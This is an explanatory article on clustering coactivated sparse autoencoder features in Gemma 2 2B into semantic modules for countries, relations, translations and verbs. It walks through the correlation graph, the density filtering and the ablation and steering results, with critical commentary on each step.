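# Finding semantic modules in language models by clustering coactivated sparse autoencoder features

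## What the method groups, and why single features are not enough

Clustering coactivated features is a way to find the parts of a large language model that together represent one idea. It starts from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as mentions of China or words that begin with "l". The method groups features that are active on the same stretches of a short prompt. It then tests a group by switching it off or turning it up and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected from the group's supposed meaning. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed the procedure in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, working mostly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weights model that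 Google released in 2024.

Each test question combines a concept and a relation. In "What is the capital city of China?" the concept is China and the relation is "capital city of", and the model needs both to answer "Beijing". If a group of features represents China, then with that group switched off the model should still name a capital, but not China's. Amplifying a group for Nigeria at the same time should make the model answer "Abuja".

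### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemma 2 2B is a transformer, a stack of 26 layers. At every token, it carries a vector of 2,304 numbers, called the residual stream, from one layer to the next. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so a contribution from layer 3 is still there at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

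Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean much. The common explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than its vector has dimensions, and it manages this by letting their directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to pull the overlapping directions apart again. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (this is Zhi-Hong Deng, not the Ruixuan Deng of the coactivation paper), it has an encoder and a decoder:

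$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token and one layer. The encoder turns it into $z$, a much longer list of numbers, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of that list to zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a fixed direction and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The network is trained to keep both this error and the number of non-zero entries in $z$ small. Having few non-zero entries makes the dictionary interpretable, since a network with no limit on them could copy $x$ well without isolating individual features.

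A feature is one entry of the dictionary. Liu and Deng treat it as an encoder column, which determines when the feature is active, paired with a decoder row, which is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. The feature's activation at a token is a single number, $z_i$, which is usually zero. Over a thirty-token prompt, each feature therefore has a series of thirty activations, and the coactivation method compares these series.

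Features come out of training without names. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows the passages on which a feature is most active, with a short description that another language model wrote after reading such passages. These descriptions are convenient but somewhat unreliable. Liu and Deng object that they summarise the contexts in which a feature appears, but not how suppressing the feature changes the model's computation. They instead used a feature's decoder row to identify which next tokens it makes more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, on average 24% of a layer's features promoted a coherent cluster of tokens, such as variants of one word. That percentage depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each of their three criteria at the median of layer 16, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Still, a feature with a clear description may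 not correspond to something the model is about to output.

Features also vary widely in how often they are active. Activation density is the fraction of tokens in a large corpus on which a feature is active, so a feature active on 50 out of 100,000 tokens has a density of 0.05%. A feature about China should have a low density, because most text is not about China. A feature active on a third of all tokens is more likely to represent something about grammar or position, and the coactivation method discards such features.

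### Switching features off and turning them up

Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero while the model runs. By the decoder equation, this subtracts $z_iW_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ from the residual stream at that layer. If the experimenter also adds the reconstruction error back, as in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), inserting the SAE does not change the output by itself, so any difference comes from the missing feature.

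Ablating a single feature can have a clear effect. Liu and Deng ablated features that promote a coherent cluster of tokens in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompt where each feature was most active. They measured the change in the logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) of the token that the feature most promotes. Across sixteen runs, the median change lay between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar size from the same layer. These conditions favoured a large effect, because each feature was at its strongest and the outcome was the score of the token it most promotes. A harder test is whether the model can still answer a question about China after losing one China feature.

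To amplify a feature, the experimenter raises its activation by a proportion of its largest recorded activation. This proportion is the steering strength, α. If the recorded maximum is 60 and α = 0.1, amplification adds 6. Tying the increase to the maximum puts features on a common scale, since adding 6 would overwhelm a feature whose activation never exceeds 2.

The usual measure of how much an intervention changed the output is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before it ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

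$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Beijing" and "Madrid", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An ablation that leaves these unchanged has a divergence of zero. One that shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. One that reverses the original probabilities, to 0.1 and 0.9, has a divergence of about 1.76.

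KL divergence measures how much an ablation changes the model's output distribution, but not which answers change. An ablation that replaces "Beijing" with "Madrid" and one that replaces it with a stray bracket can have exactly the same KL divergence, although only the first suggests that the ablated features had to do with China. Anyone using the measure to find meaningful groups also has to look at the new answers.

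### Why one idea takes many features

Part of the reason is that each layer has its own SAE. Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for the Gemma 2 models, has a separate dictionary for the residual stream after each layer. Feature 7112 at layer 0 has no built-in connection to feature 7112 at layer 1, or to any other feature there. Yet the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so a direction for China that persists through ten layers will appear in ten dictionaries, under unrelated numbers and perhaps with differently worded descriptions. At about 16,000 features per layer, the narrower of the two widths that Chanin and colleagues examine, the SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B have more than 400,000 features in total.

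Ablating one China feature at layer 5 also removes its contribution to the residual stream at layer 6, but the model may still have the same information from another source. Other features at the same layer may carry overlapping information, a later layer can rebuild what was lost, and attention may already have copied it elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found such copying with a simpler piece of knowledge, the first letter of a word. Past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, their ablations at the word itself had little effect, because attention had by then moved the letter to the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating one feature in one place can therefore have little effect even when the feature does represent the concept being studied.

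A concept can also be spread over several features within a single dictionary, because broad features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with first describing this feature splitting. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two features for tokens that begin with "l", number 7112 for the lowercase letter and number 7657 for the uppercase one.

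They also had a way to count such splits. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a first letter from a single SAE feature, then allowed it a second feature, then a third. Where an additional feature improved the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) by more than 0.03, they counted a split. For "L" the second feature brought a marked improvement; for "N" it made hardly any difference. Splits were also more frequent in sparser SAEs. The number of features that an idea occupies thus varies from idea to idea, and it depends partly on settings that the SAE's designers chose, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to read a model's concepts straight off the dictionary. (Chanin and colleagues are more worried by a relative of splitting that they call absorption, where a broad feature stays inactive on cases it ought to cover. It belongs with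 the doubts about SAEs taken up later.)

Grouping by coactivation works better for some of these scattered features than for others. China features at different layers should all be active on the token "China", so they are easy to group. The two "l" features should hardly ever be active together, since no token begins with both a lowercase and an uppercase letter, so coactivation gives little basis for linking them. The method can recover only the features that the model uses for an idea in a given prompt, which may be considerably fewer than all the dictionary's features on the subject.

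### From grouping by hand to grouping by coactivation

Researchers who trace a model's computation already had to group related features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next token. Its features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The graph's nodes include the features active on the prompt, and each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Even after weak contributors are pruned, a graph can have hundreds of nodes. To make it readable, a person reads the feature descriptions and groups related nodes by hand into "supernodes", such as one for features about Texas and another for features about capitals. This takes time, and two people may well group the same nodes differently.

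The coactivation method tries to automate that grouping without computing an attribution graph. An attribution edge estimates one feature's influence on another, whereas coactivation only shows that two features were active on the same tokens, which can happen when neither affects the other. Researchers therefore have to ablate and amplify a group afterwards to show that it has an effect in the model.

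Deng and colleagues want a group to be semantically coherent, meaning that its features share a subject. The group should also recur across contexts, so that a question about China's currency activates much the same China features as a question about its capital. Finally, manipulating the group should change the output predictably. This last requirement is the most demanding because a test of it can clearly fail. Feature descriptions are loose enough that a sympathetic reader can find a theme in many collections of them, but if we turn the China group off and the Nigeria group up, we can check whether the model answers "Abuja" when asked for China's capital.

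The paper's claims changed between versions. The first preprint, from June 2025, covered only facts about countries and called the modules "composable" in its title. The NeurIPS 2025 listing, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, has the same scope. The paper was revised in October 2025 and April 2026, then published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. By then it also covered translating words and transforming verbs, and "causal" had replaced "composable" in the title. The published abstract adds that groups capture concepts and relations more fully than individual features do. It still reports that concept and relation groups combine, but on the verb task they mostly did not, so "causal" may have been the safer word.

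The procedure itself has five steps:

1. Run the model on a short prompt and record the activations of SAE features at every layer and token.
2. Link features whose activations correlate strongly across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Remove the features with high activation density and split what remains into connected groups, the components.
4. Ablate the components in turn, compare the results across prompts, and choose or combine components into a module for each concept and each relation.
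5. Ablate the modules that match the prompt, amplify others in their place, and check whether the model gives the answer that fits the amplified ones.

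## Building a coactivation graph from one prompt

Deng and colleagues build a separate graph for each combination of a concept and a relation, each from a single prompt. Their tasks cover three facts about each of ten countries, translations of eleven English words into three languages, and five transformations of each of eight verbs, for a total of 103 prompts. The method uses existing SAEs, so it requires no training, and they collected the activations on one graphics card.

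### From a prompt to a short list of features

The prompt for China's capital starts with three solved examples. The first is "The capital city of Peru is Lima." The next two repeat the sentence for South Korea (Seoul) and Saudi Arabia (Riyadh). The prompt ends with "The capital city of China is", for the model to complete with "Beijing". The prompt is 32 tokens long if every word and full stop is one token. The prompts about currencies and languages use the same three countries in the same order. The other two tasks also put three solved examples before the open question.

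At each token and layer, a Gemma Scope SAE encodes the residual stream as 16,384 feature activations. Deng and colleagues exclude the beginning-of-sequence token. This makes sense because two features with large activations on that token would correlate strongly regardless of their activations on the rest of the prompt. The activations for layer $\ell$ form a table $\Phi_\ell$ with one row per remaining token and one column per feature.

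These SAEs set most activations to zero with a function called JumpReLU, which leaves an activation unchanged if it is above a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise replaces it with zero. A feature for China that responds faintly to "Korea" can therefore have an activation of exactly zero there, which makes the correlations below cleaner than the underlying responses.

Even after this step, many features are active at each token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits in the same model, used Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width with about 100 active features per token in each layer. Deng and colleagues keep a feature only if it is among the five most active in its layer at one or more tokens:

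$$S_\ell = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \{\, i \mid \Phi_\ell[t,i] \in \text{top-}5(\Phi_\ell[t,:]) \,\}$$

For 32 tokens this gives at most 160 features per layer, or 4,160 over the 26 layers, out of 425,984 in total. The real number must be lower, because repeated words activate many of the same features. This is a much smaller selection than in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which had between 10,700 and 31,100 candidate features to score per example because it counted every feature whose activation differed between two versions of a prompt.

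Deng and colleagues justify the limit by the computation it saves. Comparing every feature in one layer with every feature in the next would take about 268 million correlations, while the limit keeps the number to at most 25,600. Keeping the strongest features is also reasonable because the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation.

The ranking uses raw activations, so it favours features whose values are generally large. The method also ranks features before removing dense ones. If five generic features outrank a China feature at the token "China", the China feature drops out, and the density filter later discards the five that displaced it. Filtering by density first would avoid this with almost no extra work.

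Once a feature is on the list, the method uses its activations at every token in the prompt, not just those where it ranked in the top five. Looking beyond the final token is useful because features that are inactive there can still have an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined ablations in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 548 ablations with a non-negligible effect, 213 involved features that were never active at the final token.

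### Drawing edges between adjacent layers

The algorithm compares every selected feature in one layer with every selected feature in the next. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the activations of two such features at token $t$. Their Pearson correlation over the $T$ tokens of the prompt is

$$\rho = \frac{T\sum x_ty_t - \sum x_t \sum y_t}{\sqrt{\left(T\sum x_t^2 - (\sum x_t)^2\right)\left(T\sum y_t^2 - (\sum y_t)^2\right)}}$$

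The value of $\rho$ is 1 when one series is a rescaled copy of the other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If $\rho$ exceeds 0.9, the algorithm draws an edge from the feature in the lower layer to the one in the higher layer. The preprint, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also gave each edge a weight of min(1, $\rho$). The published version does not mention weights, which are not needed to split the graph into connected groups.

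Pearson correlation suits this comparison because it ignores scale. A feature that peaks at 5 in layer 3 can correlate perfectly with one that peaks at 80 in layer 4, so activations from different dictionaries don't need rescaling.

Linking only adjacent layers suits the residual stream, which carries most of its content from one layer to the next. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) had already compared features in adjacent layers and found a considerable number of "pass-through" features, which correlate highly with a feature of similar meaning in the layer before. A coactivation graph can link these easily. The paper also found new features with no counterpart in the layer before, and others that behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier features, which are harder to link. For example, if two layer-8 features are each active on a different token, and a layer-9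 feature is active on both tokens, the layer-9 feature correlates with each of them at only about 0.70, so the algorithm would draw neither edge.

Features in the same layer never have an edge between them, but they can still end up in one group. For example, two layer-5 features active only on "China" both have a correlation of 1 with any layer-6 feature active only on "China", so they are connected through that feature. The method can therefore group some of the features produced by feature splitting within a single dictionary, provided they are active on the same token.

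The paper doesn't specify whether the SAEs' reconstructions replace the residual stream while feature activations are being recorded. Deng and colleagues run the prompt through the model "integrated with" the SAEs, and when they later manipulate features, they replace the residual stream at each layer with the SAE's reconstruction. If they also did this while recording, anything the layer-5 SAE failed to reconstruct would never have reached layer 6, and features in adjacent layers would probably correlate more strongly than they do in the unmodified model. Anyone replicating the work would have to check the project's public code to find out.

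More generally, correlation does not capture conditional dependence, meaning whether two features still vary together once the activity of the others is known. The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* points this out and works towards a "precision graph", which keeps only the conditional links. Such a graph would better show which features are directly related, but it would be very hard to estimate from one prompt, with hundreds of features and only 32 tokens. Deng and colleagues use correlation, which is cruder but needs very little data.

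### Pruning the graph and splitting it

Next, the algorithm looks up each feature's activation density on Neuronpedia and removes those with a density above 0.01, or 1%. The cutoff follows Neuronpedia's own convention for which features count as sparse and interpretable. Because each edge depends only on the two features it joins, removing the dense features before or after drawing the edges gives the same graph. (Only the earlier top-five selection is sensitive to the order.)

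The algorithm then drops features that have no edges left and splits the rest into weakly connected components. Two features belong to the same component if a path connects them when edge directions are ignored. The algorithm finds the components with a breadth-first search, which starts at any feature and collects its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds nothing new. The search then starts again from a feature it has not reached.

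Finding components this way requires no preset number of groups and no random starting point, so the same recorded activations always give the same components. A feature can belong to only one component per prompt, which is a limitation if the model uses it for two purposes at once.

In the preprint, a prompt about a country typically gives around 70 components. When Deng and colleagues ablated these one at a time, two or three usually changed the output far more than the rest. Choosing among the components is a separate step.

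### A constructed example

This example uses invented activations to show the arithmetic. On the 32-token prompt about China's capital, one feature has an activation of 1 on "China" and 0 on every other token. We compare it with several possible features in the next layer.

If the other feature is also active only on "China", the correlation is exactly 1, whether its activation there is 0.5 or 50.

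Now suppose that the other feature has an activation of 1 on "China" and 0.5 on "Seoul". Its activations add up to 1.5 and their squares to 1.25, so

$$\rho = \frac{32 \times 1 - 1 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{(32 \times 1 - 1^2)(32 \times 1.25 - 1.5^2)}} = \frac{30.5}{\sqrt{31 \times 37.75}} \approx 0.89$$

That is just below the cutoff, so the two features are not connected. They would be connected if the activation on "Seoul" were at most about 0.47.

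A feature for country names in general would be active on all four countries. Let it have an activation of 1 on "Peru", "Korea", "Arabia" and "China":

$$\rho = \frac{32 \times 1 - 1 \times 4}{\sqrt{(32 \times 1 - 1^2)(32 \times 4 - 4^2)}} = \frac{28}{\sqrt{31 \times 112}} \approx 0.48$$

The algorithm therefore keeps the China feature separate from the general country feature. It could not do so without the solved examples, because in the six-token prompt "The capital city of China is", both features are active only once, on the same token, so their correlation is 1.

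| Tokens on which the second feature is active | ρ with examples (32 tokens) | ρ without examples (6 tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "China" only | 1 | 1 |
| "China", and "Seoul" at half strength | 0.89 | 1 |
| every country name | 0.48 | 1 |
| the final "is" only | −0.03 | −0.20 |

The China feature and the country feature separate only when the prompt mentions another country. A longer prompt alone isn't enough. If we replaced the solved examples with 26 tokens about the weather, the two features would still correlate at 1. Length also has little effect on the correlation when two features partly overlap. If a second feature in the six-token prompt were also active at half strength on another word, the correlation would be 0.88, almost the same as in the longer prompt.

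### What the solved examples contribute

A large corpus naturally contains this kind of contrast. Some passages are about Peru and others about China, so a general country feature is active in both, while a China feature is active only in the passages about China. A single prompt has to include the contrast, and the solved examples provide it. The method needs few prompts partly because each one acts as a small, carefully chosen corpus.

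The choice of examples determines which features the algorithm can separate. South Korea and Saudi Arabia are both in Asia, so a feature for Asian countries would be active on three tokens of the China prompt. It would correlate with a China feature at about 0.56, which would keep it out of the China component. But none of the three example countries is in Europe, so in the France prompt a feature for European countries would be active only on "France", and the algorithm could not separate it from a feature for France itself.

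This problem could affect all six of the European countries among the ten that Deng and colleagues study, counting Russia, which is partly European. Adding Italy to the solved examples would reveal it, because any feature that then dropped out of the component for France would have represented something broader than France. Comparing the capital, currency and language prompts would not reveal it, because all three use the same example countries.

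The examples help less with identifying relations. Every sentence in the prompt asks for a capital city, so a feature for capital cities and one for city governments could both be active on the four occurrences of "city" and nowhere else. They would then correlate at 1, and this prompt could not be used to separate them. Separating relations requires comparing different prompts, or using a prompt that mixes questions about capitals with questions about currencies. Deng and colleagues did not build such mixed prompts.

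### When a component follows a token

A more general worry follows from analyzing the algorithm, though Deng and colleagues do not report it. In the 32-token prompt, nine tokens occur only once: "Peru", "Lima", "South", "Korea", "Seoul", "Saudi", "Arabia", "Riyadh" and "China". If two features in adjacent layers are active only on the same one of these tokens, their correlation is 1, whatever they represent.

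On "China", such features might include one for the country, one for porcelain, one for words that start with "Ch" and one for the last item in a list. If they are among the strongest in their layers and pass the density filter, the algorithm will put them in the same component. They may well share a subject as well as a token, because sparse features active on that word are usually about China. But the correlation cannot show whether they share a subject, so a component may reflect a token position as much as a meaning.

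SAE features are especially prone to chance correlations because they are active on so few tokens. Two features that are each active on only one token will correlate strongly if it is the same token, whereas two features that are each active on thirty tokens would have to match on all thirty, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Some oddities in the components fit this explanation. Deng and colleagues found that some components for the word "beautiful" included features that Neuronpedia describes as being about Scotland. They suggest that these features have more than one meaning. That may be right, but a Scotland feature that was active on "beautiful" in the prompt would join the component whether or not it had other meanings.

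The graph has 70 components, more than twice the number of tokens, so there is not simply one component per token. Features that are active on every "city" or every "is" form their own groups, and the features for one token can split into several components if a layer between them has no suitable link.

The leading China components from the capital and currency prompts are identical, but this recurrence does not establish that they represent the country. Both prompts contain the word "China" after the same three countries and in almost the same place. Counting each word as one token, it is the 31st of 32 tokens in the capital prompt and the 30th of 32 in the currency prompt. Features for the word, for the country and for the last country in a list would therefore all recur.

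Later experiments show that the country components cannot consist only of features for the fourth country in a list. Deng and colleagues test the components on a differently worded question without solved examples, and the country components still change the model's answers. The experiments don't show how many of these components' features represent the country and how many represent other things about the word "China" or merely activate alongside it.

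A suitable control would be a prompt that refers to China twice, once by name and once in another way, such as "the PRC". Features for the country should be active at both mentions, while features for the word or its place in the prompt should be active at only one. In a 40-token prompt, the two kinds of feature would correlate at about 0.70, so the algorithm would separate them. If the original component stayed together in this prompt, that would be good evidence that it represents the country. If it broke up, ablating the parts separately would show which of them changes the answer. Deng and colleagues do not report such a test, though it would need only one extra prompt per country.

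### Chains and gaps

Two features joined by an edge have similar activations, but a component can contain features that are many edges apart. Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two series after subtracting each one's mean, and these angles can add up along a path. If every edge has a correlation of 0.9, features two edges apart may correlate at as little as 0.62, and features three edges apart at as little as 0.22. Features four edges apart can have a negative correlation.

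Here is how this could happen in the China prompt, again with constructed numbers. Five features in consecutive layers are active only on "China" and on the final "is":

| Layer | Activation on "China" | Activation on final "is" | ρ with the layer above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | |

Every neighbouring pair of features passes the cutoff, so all five features belong to one component. But the features in layers 10 and 14 are never active on the same token, and their correlation is −0.03.

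This may be what we want, because attention copies information to the final token, and a group that includes the information about China there would be more complete than one that stopped at "China". But the layer-14 feature could equally represent Beijing, or a prediction that the next word is the name of a large city. A single feature in layer 12 is enough to join the two groups, and nothing in the component shows that the subject has changed.

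The ban on skipping layers can cause the opposite failure, splitting one module into several components. Suppose China features run from layer 0 to layer 20, but the one at layer 9 ranks sixth at its best token and so isn't selected. The features below and above the gap then form separate components, even if all their pairwise correlations are 1. Ablating only one component would leave part of the China information in place. Edges between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+2$ would close such gaps but would also create more routes for unrelated groups to merge.

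Judging by the number of components, the graph seems to fragment more readily than it collapses into one large group. That is probably the better way to fail, because combining components afterwards, as Deng and colleagues do for two of their three tasks, is easier than splitting a component that has merged two subjects.

### What the density filter discards

Deng and colleagues also ablated the dense features in preliminary experiments, which made the model's output incoherent in both grammar and meaning. They conclude that these features have critical but unexplored functions, and they analyze only the sparse ones.

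By then, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) had already studied those functions in Gemma Scope SAEs on the same model. It mostly uses "dense" for features active on more than 10% of tokens, ten times the cutoff in the coactivation method. So we can't learn much from its results about features active on 1% to 10% of tokens, which the filter also removes.

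Dense features seem to reflect signals that are nearly always present in the residual stream, rather than being a by-product of how SAEs are trained. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions spanned by the dense features at layer 25 from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the dense features reappeared. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

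A search for concepts can do without some of these signals. Sun and colleagues found features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. The China prompt contains the same sentence four times, so a feature for the third word of a sentence would be active on every "city" and could join the group for capital cities. The density filter helps by removing such features. Other dense features, near the end of the model, affect how spread out the next-token probabilities are without favouring any particular answer.

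Leaving out a third group of dense features is more of a loss. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposed dense features that seem to track which topic is active, and the topics vary with the text. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They amplified such features and asked another language model to judge which of the two topics the resulting text was closer to. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when it compared the text with examples from the same passage, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. So these features appear to take on a specific meaning in each context. They may help track which country a question is about, but the coactivation method would never include them in a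 module.

The filter can also remove features close to the answer. One of the verb tasks asks for a word's first letter. Sun and colleagues list dense features at layer 25 that raise or lower the probability of many tokens with the same initial. Feature 7342 does this for "I" (density 0.13) and feature 2651 for "U" (density 0.11). Both letters are correct answers in the task (for "include" and "understand"), but the filter excludes both features. Deng and colleagues could still build a fairly effective first-letter module from sparse features, so a module can work well and still leave out part of the mechanism.

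However, the incoherent output does not necessarily mean that the ablated features have an important function of their own. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that jointly reconstruct the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. These features make up about 1% of those in use but account for 2 to 66 times their share of the total effect of ablations. In four models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families, most of the damage came from removing the part of their contribution that lies outside that direction. This would be expected if the features normally cancel one another there and an ablation upsets the balance.

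The two lowest figures in that study were for Gemma models, so the problem may be milder in Gemma 2 2B. These also may not be the dense features that Deng and colleagues ablated, although Sun and colleagues do list dense features that reconstruct the leading principal components. Still, the preliminary result is a good reason to leave dense features out of a test about China, because an ablation that ruins every sentence cannot show what the model knows about one country. The result is weaker evidence about what those features do.

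### How far the settings carry over

The algorithm has three numerical settings: five features per token, a correlation cutoff of 0.9 and a density cutoff of 0.01. Deng and colleagues report how often steering succeeds at each strength they tried, but they don't report results for other values of these three settings. We therefore don't know whether the China component would change much with a correlation cutoff of 0.8 or with the top ten features per token. They describe changing the settings only for transcoders, where they lowered the correlation cutoff to 0.7 and skipped the density filter.

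The cutoff of 0.9 is also stricter for concepts that appear once in the prompt than for relations that appear in every sentence. In the 32-token prompt, a feature active on one token loses its edge to an otherwise identical partner if the partner's activation on a second token exceeds about 47% of its activation on the first. For a feature that is equally active on four tokens, as many relation features may be, the partner's activation on a fifth token can reach about 89% of its activation on each of the other four before the edge disappears.

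The effect of a fixed density cutoff depends on the size of the dictionary. With 100 active features per token out of 16,384, the average density is 0.6%. A dictionary four times as wide with the same number of active features would average 0.15%, so a 1% cutoff would remove a smaller share of its features. The groups may also change with dictionary size. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for clusters of features that occur together over a corpus and found that these clusters become smaller and less common as SAEs get wider.

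Checking all this would take little compute, because the recorded activations do not depend on any of the three settings. A follow-up could rebuild the 103 graphs at several values of each setting without rerunning the model on those prompts, and count how many features remain in each China component.

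## Choosing the components that stand for a concept or a relation

A prompt about China's capital yields about 70 components, and the graph does not show which one represents China. Deng and colleagues automatically ablate the components one at a time to find those that affect the answer, then choose by hand which of these to use. The rules for choosing differ between the three tasks.

### Ranking components by KL divergence

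Each component's score is the KL divergence caused by ablating it, and these scores rank the components for each prompt. The main example is the translation of "love" into Spanish, French and German. In all three prompts, two of the top three components represent "love" and the third represents the language. The remaining components have much smaller effects, and most other prompts show a similar gap after the first two or three components.

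The number of strong components varies by prompt. For the verb "hide", the first-letter prompt has one strong component for the verb and one for the relation. The past-tense prompt has two for the relation, and the capitalization prompt has three. Keeping only the top three components for every prompt would therefore lose part of what the model uses to capitalize "hide".

Ablating components one at a time can also miss important ones, because two components that carry the same information would both rank low. The two "love" components both rank high, so neither can fully replace the other.

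When Deng and colleagues ablate features, they also lose the SAE's reconstruction error, because the SAE's output replaces the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the ablated reconstruction with an intact one, so that the two runs differ only in the missing feature. Deng and colleagues say only that they compare with the "original" distribution. If that comes from the unmodified model, every component's score includes some effect from losing the reconstruction error. This probably wouldn't change which components rank highest, but it would make low scores hard to interpret.

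A high score doesn't show what a component represents, either. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China component, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97% to at most 5%. When they ablated the capital-city component, it fell to 6.4%. If we count only "Beijing" against all other tokens together, the first divergence is at least

$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.05} + 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.95} \approx 2.8$$

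and the second is at least 2.5. The scores could be nearly the same, although one ablation removed the country and the other the relation. To tell them apart, we need to know what each component is about.

### Why feature descriptions were not enough

Deng and colleagues first read the Neuronpedia descriptions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written. The descriptions for most country components shared a recognisable theme, but none of those for components from the Spain prompts mentioned Spain. Components for "beautiful" included the Scotland features, and some components for translation languages had descriptions about programming. A keyword search would therefore miss components that clearly affect the answer.

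The features may have more than one meaning, as Deng and colleagues suggest, or the descriptions may be wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these two problems apart. Sometimes the SAE is at fault, because a feature is active on passages that have nothing in common. In other cases the passages share a topic or a word form, but the language model's description leaves this out. There are no reference descriptions to check against, and different language models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature.

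The descriptions about programming could have either cause. A feature for German might be most active in the translated menus of computer programs, and a summary of those passages could easily mention software and leave out German. Kim and colleagues compare several independently written descriptions and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, and a person checks the doubtful cases. Doing this for the few components at the top of each ranking would take fairly little work.

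*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on new passages. These should include "hard negatives", which resemble the described subject but fall outside it. To test a supposed Spain feature, one could compare its activation on new passages about Spain with its activation on passages about Portugal and Mexico. A feature for the Spanish language would also be active on many of the passages about Mexico, and a feature for Iberia would be active on those about Portugal.

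Even an accurate description may not reveal a feature's effect on the output, so the researchers had to look at that effect directly.

### Reading the changed answers

For the country facts, Deng and colleagues ablated components and looked at the model's new top tokens. They chose the components that produced the most "compositional" changes, where the new output seemed to reflect only one half of the question. For example, without the capital-city component, the model should still output something related to China, but not its capital.

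The results for China show how well this worked (probabilities in percent):

| Question about China | Before ablation | China component ablated | Relation component ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Beijing 97 | Madrid 39, Warsaw 10, Rome 9.5 | the 12, China 6.7, Beijing 6.4 |
| Currency | Yuan 80, Ren 14 | Euro 64, Lira 20, Krone 3.1 | Yuan 59, Ren 14, Yen 1.9 |
| Language | Mandarin 59, Chinese 37 | Spanish 49, English 22, French 6.7 | Chinese 24, China 18, Mandarin 11 |

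The results in the China column are convincing because the model gives the right kind of answer for the wrong country in every row, and the same component causes this for all three questions.

The relation column is more mixed. Deng and colleagues report that ablating these components raised the probability of country names. This fits the capital and language questions, where "China" enters the top five. But without the currency component, the model still gives "Yuan" a probability of 59%, and "Ren" (the start of "Renminbi") stays at 14%. For Nigeria, "Naira" falls only from 93% to 62%. So the correct currency remains the most likely answer without this component, perhaps because other features also represent the relation.

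Questions that have the same answer for several countries are also poor tests of a country component. When Deng and colleagues ablated the Nigeria component, the top answer to the language question was still "English", though it fell from 72% to 50%. That could mean the ablation failed to remove Nigeria, or that English is a likely guess for an unknown country. English is the correct language for three of the ten countries, and the euro is a correct currency for three others. Capitals give the clearest evidence because each country has a different one.

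After the China component is ablated, the model's top five capitals are all European. This is a little surprising, because the solved examples in the capital prompt include two other Asian countries, which should have kept a general feature for Asia out of the China component. If that feature were still active, we might expect Tokyo or Seoul. Later features for Asia may depend on earlier features for China, so that an ablation starting in the early layers weakens both. Recording which other features become inactive during the ablation could test this.

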